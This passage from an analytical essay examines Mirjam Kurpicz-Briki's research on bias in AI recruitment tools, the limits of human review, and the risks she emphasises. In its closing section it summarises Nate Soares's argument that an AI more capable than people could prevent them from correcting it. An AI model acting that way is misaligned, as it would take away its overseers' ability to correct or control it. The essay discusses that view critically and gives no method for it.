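Most of her recent research on the subject is part of BIAS, a European project on AI in the labour market. The project is planned to run from November 2022 to October 2026, according to her university's project page (BFH, *BIAS*). Nine institutions take part, and Kurpicz-Briki leads the technical work, according to SwissCore's *Fighting Bias in AI Tools for Recruitment*.

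The project began by asking people what they thought of such tools. *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market*, by Rigotti, Puttick and colleagues, describes interviews with 70 personnel managers and AI developers in seven countries, including Switzerland. Most liked the idea of AI in recruitment but worried about using it to manage staff. They had no common understanding of fairness, though they agreed on the need for human oversight and transparency. In a parallel survey of workers, most of the early respondents had a fairly negative attitude to AI in the labour market. The difference is unsurprising, since managers and developers choose or build these tools and workers are subject to them.

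The project's main product is the Debiaser, a prototype for finding and reducing bias when software preselects applicants. Kurpicz-Briki explains its three parts in SocietyByte's *The Debiaser*. The first uses case-based reasoning, in which the program handles a new application by finding similar earlier ones and reusing the solutions that worked. People select these earlier cases by hand, so the result depends on whether they can recognise a fair decision. The second part is meant to explain which words in a text led to a decision, and so to expose bias in the training data. The third part measures and reduces stereotypes in the language models themselves, in several European languages.

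Progress on measuring bias is easier to document than progress on removing it. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024) provides a technical description and code for detecting bias. *Mitigating Diversity Biases of AI in the Labor Market*, a list of publications in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, includes two further papers that Kurpicz-Briki co-wrote, one on labour-market bias in German embeddings (2024) and one on German prompts to GPT models (2025). The second is closer to what chatbot users see. But in the project's CORDIS report for the period to April 2025, the most significant results, including the tools for reducing bias, were still expected to come later.

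aiLights' *Inside the BIAS Project* (2026), the announcement of her talk in May 2026, describes the aim as finding out how bias can be recognised and "reduced or dealt with". Neither the report nor the announcement gives a figure for how much the Debiaser reduces bias.

### Can anyone remove it?

In January 2023 she told Jacobi that there was no way yet to remove a bias from a dataset, and called preventing discrimination a Herculean task. Two months later, in the podcast that SocietyByte transcribed, she said that removing biases from training data and language models was part of her group's research. She added that the easiest solution would be for society to stop repeating stereotypes, which cannot happen overnight. In 2024 she wrote that research had not yet conclusively solved the problem ("noch nicht abschliessend gelöst").

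These statements are compatible if "remove" means "remove completely". Partial remedies existed well before the interview, and her 2021 paper with Leoni lists several. Developers can delete particular documents before training, adjust the finished embeddings or correct the application that uses them. The paper also cites Gonen and Goldberg's objection that adjusting embeddings mostly hides the bias. A newspaper reader in 2023 could easily have concluded that nothing helped, and the 2024 wording is better in this respect.

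Removing bias completely would also require agreement on what an unbiased model is, and there is none. As Puttick and colleagues explain in the 2025 review, some measures count a model as biased only if it contains harmful stereotypes, while another counts any departure from neutrality. A model that associated "nurse" with men would fail the neutrality measure even though that association contradicts the stereotype. Kurpicz-Briki told Jacobi that society as a whole, not a small group, should discuss what it wants in the data.

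Apertus gives her caution some support. Swissinfo reports that its developers filtered the training data to reduce sexist content, but the model still produced the stereotyped characters described above. It is an imperfect test because, according to one of the main developers, the first version did not specifically address gender inclusivity.

In the March 2023 podcast, Kurpicz-Briki also said that bias had become harder to detect because ChatGPT often gave evasive answers, such as that a topic was too sensitive. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) provides a good test of this remark. In its basic set-up, models had to match a speaker of standard German and a dialect speaker to different options, and an unbiased model would choose each about half the time. When models could also answer "None" or assign both people to the same option, the measured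 bias fell, since a neutral answer counts as no bias, but it did not disappear. The lower score may mean fairer behaviour, because a model that declines to choose does not disadvantage anyone in that instance, but it is weak evidence of how the same model will behave when a recruiter demands a ranking.

Her remark therefore holds mainly for direct questions. When Swissinfo asked about men and women, Apertus stressed that "every person is unique", yet used much the same adjectives as ChatGPT, which described women as empathetic and men as rational. Indirect tests, such as asking for stories or invented characters, avoid these evasive answers. However, bidt's *Algorithmische Darstellungsverzerrungen in Medien* (2026) points out that one stereotyped picture or text proves nothing, so the tests must be repeated many times.

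Language models still show bias in ordinary use. A team led by Lisette Espín-Noboa at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna asked many large models to name experts in physics. The models tended to suggest older, highly cited men with strong ties to the United States, according to News.at's *Forschende zeigen KI-Bias bei Expertensuche auf* (2026). Some of this may reflect who has the most citations, but a conference organiser who relied on the list would still repeat the imbalance.

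Deleting information does sometimes work. Researchers at the University of Zurich had four models rate 50 statements on controversial topics, with and without a named author, in 192,000 evaluations. Swissinfo's *AI systems show strong bias against Chinese texts* reports that the models' ratings agreed in over 90 per cent of cases when no author was named. When the prompt attributed the same text to a person from China, approval fell in all four, including the Chinese model DeepSeek. The researchers recommend leaving out the author's identity, which is sensible here because the label alone caused the drop. Removing such information from a job application is harder, because the hobbies and career it describes may also reveal it.

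## How does she want language models to be used, and which risks does she stress?

Kurpicz-Briki wants people to use language models as tools and to remain responsible for the results. She calls this augmented intelligence, and she explained it most fully in SocietyByte's *Is Augmented Intelligence the AI of the future?* (2021), well before ChatGPT. Computers are good at processing large amounts of data, she wrote, but they cannot reflect on a decision or question it morally. She therefore wants computers to supply information and people to make the decisions, whereas AI was long meant to replace people in many tasks. In her example, a voice assistant lists nearby restaurants and the user decides where to eat, bearing in mind that the list may omit a much closer one.

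She also argues in the article that there are certain things a computer cannot do and "therefore should not do". This argument no longer holds once machines learn to do those things. Her appeal to responsibility is stronger, because a rejected job applicant can demand an explanation from an employer but not from a program, however capable.

She has kept to the idea since, with small changes in wording. Hesse collected statements from five experts for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, in *The collaboration between humans and machines needs to be redefined*. In hers, Kurpicz-Briki describes AI as a decision-making aid that should not replace humans. The page is undated but refers to a 2019 book as a current bestseller, so the statement is probably older than ChatGPT, though it could come from before or after the 2021 article. In January 2023 she told Jacobi that people had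 once started writing on keyboards and now had tools that wrote for them, but somebody still had to check the text and put it in context.

Two months later she was slightly more permissive. In spirit (2023), a magazine of her university, she said that the human "mostly" ("meistens") makes the actual decision, and that fundamental decisions still need human involvement. She did not define "fundamental" there, but her older interview with Back suggests which decisions she may mean. In it, she said that using AI to sort screws causes far fewer problems than using it to judge people, and that one should look especially closely at decisions about people, resources and who is included in society.

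### Five questions, and a pile of job applications

Her advice can be summarised as five questions, though she doesn't list them in any of these pieces. Does the task tolerate errors? What data leave the organisation? What is the system allowed to decide? Who checks the result? Who is responsible for it?

Screening job applications is a good case to try them on, because Kurpicz-Briki has studied recruiting software with Caroline Straub, a professor of human resource management at the same university. Their project was about active sourcing, in which recruiters approach people who have not applied, but the selection works in much the same way.

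Suppose that 200 people apply for a job, 20 of them suitable and 180 unsuitable, and that a program classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. It shortlists 18 suitable and 18 unsuitable people and rejects the other 164, including 2 suitable ones. A recruiter who reads the 36 shortlisted applications carefully can remove the 18 unsuitable people but won't see the 2 suitable ones the program rejected, just as someone who asks a voice assistant for a restaurant won't hear about one it leaves out.

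In a BFH interview with both researchers, *Active sourcing remains human-centered* (14 February 2025), Kurpicz-Briki names both kinds of error, saying that companies overlook good candidates and pay for needless interviews, while candidates risk discrimination. An accuracy of 90 per cent also does not show whom the errors affect. If half of the 20 suitable applicants were women and the program missed two women and no men, its accuracy would still be 90 per cent.

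Many AI products run in a browser and send whatever the user enters to the provider. In her 2024 article for companies, Kurpicz-Briki calls this tricky for personal or internal data. A job application consists almost entirely of personal data, so an employer has to decide whether the transfer is acceptable before anyone pastes one into a chatbot. A model that runs on the employer's own computers would avoid the transfer, though it can be just as prejudiced. Small language models make local use more practical, and they were the subject of her online talk on 30 March 2026. The announcement, aiLights' *The Potential of Small Language Models*, mentions their speed, low cost and ability to run on everyday devices, but not data protection.

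She told Jacobi that, to prevent discrimination, people must clearly define how much a program may decide and where a human has to question the results. In SocietyByte's *Active Sourcing Tools in Switzerland* (2024), Straub describes the usual division of work. A line manager sets the requirements, and a recruiter uses the tool to draw up a long list of candidates. After the two have discussed the list, somebody contacts the candidates without automation. Straub concludes that the process remains human-centred. That description fits the candidates on the list, but nobody has made any decision about the people the tool failed to find.

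In Kurpicz-Briki's part of the same project, the researchers tested two such products for bias. Outsiders usually can't inspect commercial software, so the researchers used black-box tests, entering different inputs and comparing the outputs. One product extracts information from application documents, and they found no significant difference between men's and women's documents. She told SocietyByte that this result should be treated with caution, because larger datasets and further tests of the component that matches people to jobs were still needed. One passed test doesn't show an employer that a whole product is fair. The other product was ChatGPT, where the tests detected a bias, though she gave no figure for its size.

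She warned Back that people might say the machine had decided, and then nobody would be to blame for the result. Making a particular recruiter responsible in advance removes this excuse, but it is hard on the recruiter if nobody can explain the software's output. The managers who bought the software must therefore share responsibility, because they can stop using it.

### Chatbots in schools, and the uses she welcomes

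Jacobi also asked her whether the school essay would soon disappear. She said the technology did cast doubt on essays as proof of achievement, and that people can hardly tell whether a text comes from a human or a chatbot. Detection software was in development, but she would rather include chatbots in education than try to keep them out. Students should learn to use them and to question their texts, much as they already learn to be careful with internet sources.

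She told Back that she begins teaching digital ethics to her computer science students with the ten worst examples of recent years. One is a passport-photo machine that told people of Asian origin to open their eyes wider. The class then discusses what responsibility a data engineer has. She says some students reply that they hadn't been aware of having any.

Her advice is sensible for learning but doesn't settle how to run examinations. A school that wants to know whether students can write unaided still has to test them without a chatbot. Students also have to learn something about a subject before they can question a text about it.

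She sees benefits in the technology. She told Jacobi that it had made writing more efficient, and told spirit that computers can find the relevant information in a large number of pages within seconds. In the March 2023 podcast, her colleague Matthias Stürmer suggested using language models to put difficult legal texts into simpler language, which his team had not yet tried. She called this a very nice example of inclusion, according to the transcript in SocietyByte.

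Simplifying legal texts is a demanding use of language models when judged by her own questions. If the simple version of a judgment omits a deadline, the reader may lose a claim, and the people who need the simple version are the least able to compare it with the original. A lawyer would have to check each text before publication. Checking would still be worthwhile for a leaflet that thousands of people read, but perhaps not for a single letter.

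### Do people correct the machine or copy it?

All of this advice depends on people noticing mistakes. In the slides *Der Mensch als Cyborg*, Koeszegi cites a 2024 meta-analysis that pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. Compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, the teams did worse in 58 per cent of cases and better in 42 per cent. Koeszegi lists misplaced trust, inattention and the loss of important skills among the problems of such teamwork.

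The comparison is strict. If a recruiter judges 70 per cent of applications correctly alone, a program manages 90 per cent, and the two together reach 85 per cent, the team counts as worse, although the recruiter has improved a great deal. The figures therefore show that adding a person to a good program often fails to improve on it, which is a problem for anyone who treats human review as a safeguard in itself. They don't show that AI usually makes people perform worse.

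The meta-analysis measures performance in general, however, and for discrimination the important figure is how often people follow a biased recommendation. Suppose that a program compares 100 pairs of equally good candidates, one man and one woman in each, and recommends the man 70 times. A recruiter without any preference would choose about 50 men. If the recruiter simply adopts the recommendation in 80 per cent of cases and judges the rest independently, the expected number of men is

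0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66

Human review then removes only a fifth of the bias, even though the recruiter is entirely fair. To remove half, the recruiter would have to ignore the program in half the cases, and so would save less time.

Straub interviewed ten Swiss recruitment professionals. According to SocietyByte, most had noticed that their tools found men's profiles more often, yet 60 per cent of the recruiters' direct approaches still went to men. This suggests that noticing the imbalance didn't remove it, but the sample is very small, and Straub doesn't say what share of the suitable people were men, so 60 per cent might be proportionate.

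Recruiters are not a neutral standard either. In *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) studied 42 recruiters who use AI tools to fill large numbers of posts, and found that they looked for candidates unsystematically and justified doing so. If the reviewer's judgement is haphazard, overruling the program may replace one unfairness with another.

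In her 2021 article for SocietyByte, Kurpicz-Briki wanted organisations to assess the risks afresh for each project, and to plan checks during development and repeat them regularly while the software is in use, as in ordinary risk management. In 2025 she told BFH that her team tests whether a model favours certain profiles, and runs courses to teach personnel specialists about the advantages and drawbacks of AI.

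The example of the 200 applicants supports her on this. If the recruiter reads 20 of the 164 rejected applications at random, there is a 77 per cent chance of missing both suitable people, and the check will seem to find no problem. If the company does the same for 50 such vacancies, it reads 1,000 of 8,200 rejected applications and can expect to find about 12 of the 100 suitable people. It can then see whether most of them are women or have foreign names, a pattern that no recruiter could detect in a single vacancy.

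This reply defends her full proposal convincingly. It is less helpful to a small firm with three vacancies a year, which can't collect enough cases and would have to rely on tests by the manufacturer or by researchers such as her. Her shorter statements, where she says only that a human keeps the final decision, also make the safeguard sound easier than it is.

### The risks she stresses

Discrimination comes first by a wide margin. Of six consecutive pieces in SocietyByte's list of her articles, all apparently from 2023 and 2024, four are mainly about bias or exclusion. The other two are the article for companies, which has a passage on stereotypes, and the article on films. Even as an interviewer she chose the subject. Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *On the blind spots of AI*, asked the Norwegian-based researcher Roger A. Søraa how AI excludes groups of people and whether it could also support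 diversity. (The warnings in that interview, for instance about people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, are Søraa's.)

The second risk she stresses is false information. It dominates the first half of the interview with Jacobi and takes up a paragraph of the article for companies. Opacity gets about as much space in that article. She attributes it to the complexity of the models and to companies, which often don't disclose their training data or methods. Opacity also comes up in the recruiting project as an obstacle to testing.

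She says least about data protection. The article for companies has a couple of sentences on it, and in the 2023 podcast Stürmer rather than Kurpicz-Briki discussed privacy. She hardly mentions computers' energy use as a risk. When Back asked about it, she talked about using machine learning to save electricity in data centres, which is close to the subject of her doctorate.

This order reflects her research and her audiences at least as much as her opinion. Discrimination is a natural topic for a magazine on women's issues or an interview about recruitment, and she does not call it the most serious risk of AI in any of these pieces.

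### AI in films and the loss of control

Her article on films is the only one of these pieces that discusses dangerous machines at any length. In the English version, *Threat, liberation and relationship*, she breaks down Nadine Hammele's counts. In 15 of the 29 films with a dangerous AI, the AI puts the whole of society at risk. Another 21 films are about freeing an AI from people who want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it, and 20 are about love, family or friendship. The romances and the parent-child relationships all eventually fail.

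Hammele also found that the threat had more to do with resilience or physical strength from the 1970s to the 1990s, and with cunning, manipulation and networking in the 2010s. The newer plots are closer to what some researchers fear from real systems, but Kurpicz-Briki doesn't make the comparison or say whether the threat is real. She suggests that future studies look at gender roles in newer films and at films from other cultures.

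The film article, the article for companies and her published answers to Back, Jacobi, spirit and BFH do not discuss a real loss of control over AI, human extinction or a pause in development. None of the four interviewers asked her about these subjects, and her view of them can't be inferred from their absence. Her colleague Erik Graf told Back that nobody would be able to build a true artificial intelligence even decades from now, but she did not comment on his forecast.

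Others have argued openly about which dangers should come first. *Discrimination in AI and DeepFakes* (2024), a researcher's blog post, complains that the media present AI either as the solution to every problem or as a machine that takes over humanity. It argues that this coverage rarely deals with realistic dangers, such as AI strengthening existing power relations. The main reason to put present harms first is that they already affect identifiable people. Researchers can measure these harms, and employers and courts can act on them now.

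Nate Soares puts the risk of losing control of AI first. acTVism's *Forscher warnt „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten* (2025) is a German transcript of an interview about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion. The argument is roughly that developers can't determine exactly what goals advanced systems acquire in training, and that a system more capable than people could prevent people from correcting it. Extinction would be irreversible, whereas a company can retest a discriminatory recruiting tool and compensate its victims. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, partly because of the risk of losing control of civilisation.

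Much of the disagreement is about how likely such systems are and how soon they could arrive, and rapid progress since 2023 has weakened the objection that they are too distant to matter. The answer also affects how widely advice like Kurpicz-Briki's applies. An employer who limits what a recruiting program may decide can reasonably expect it to stay within that limit, but those who fear a loss of control doubt that a system much more capable than its users would.
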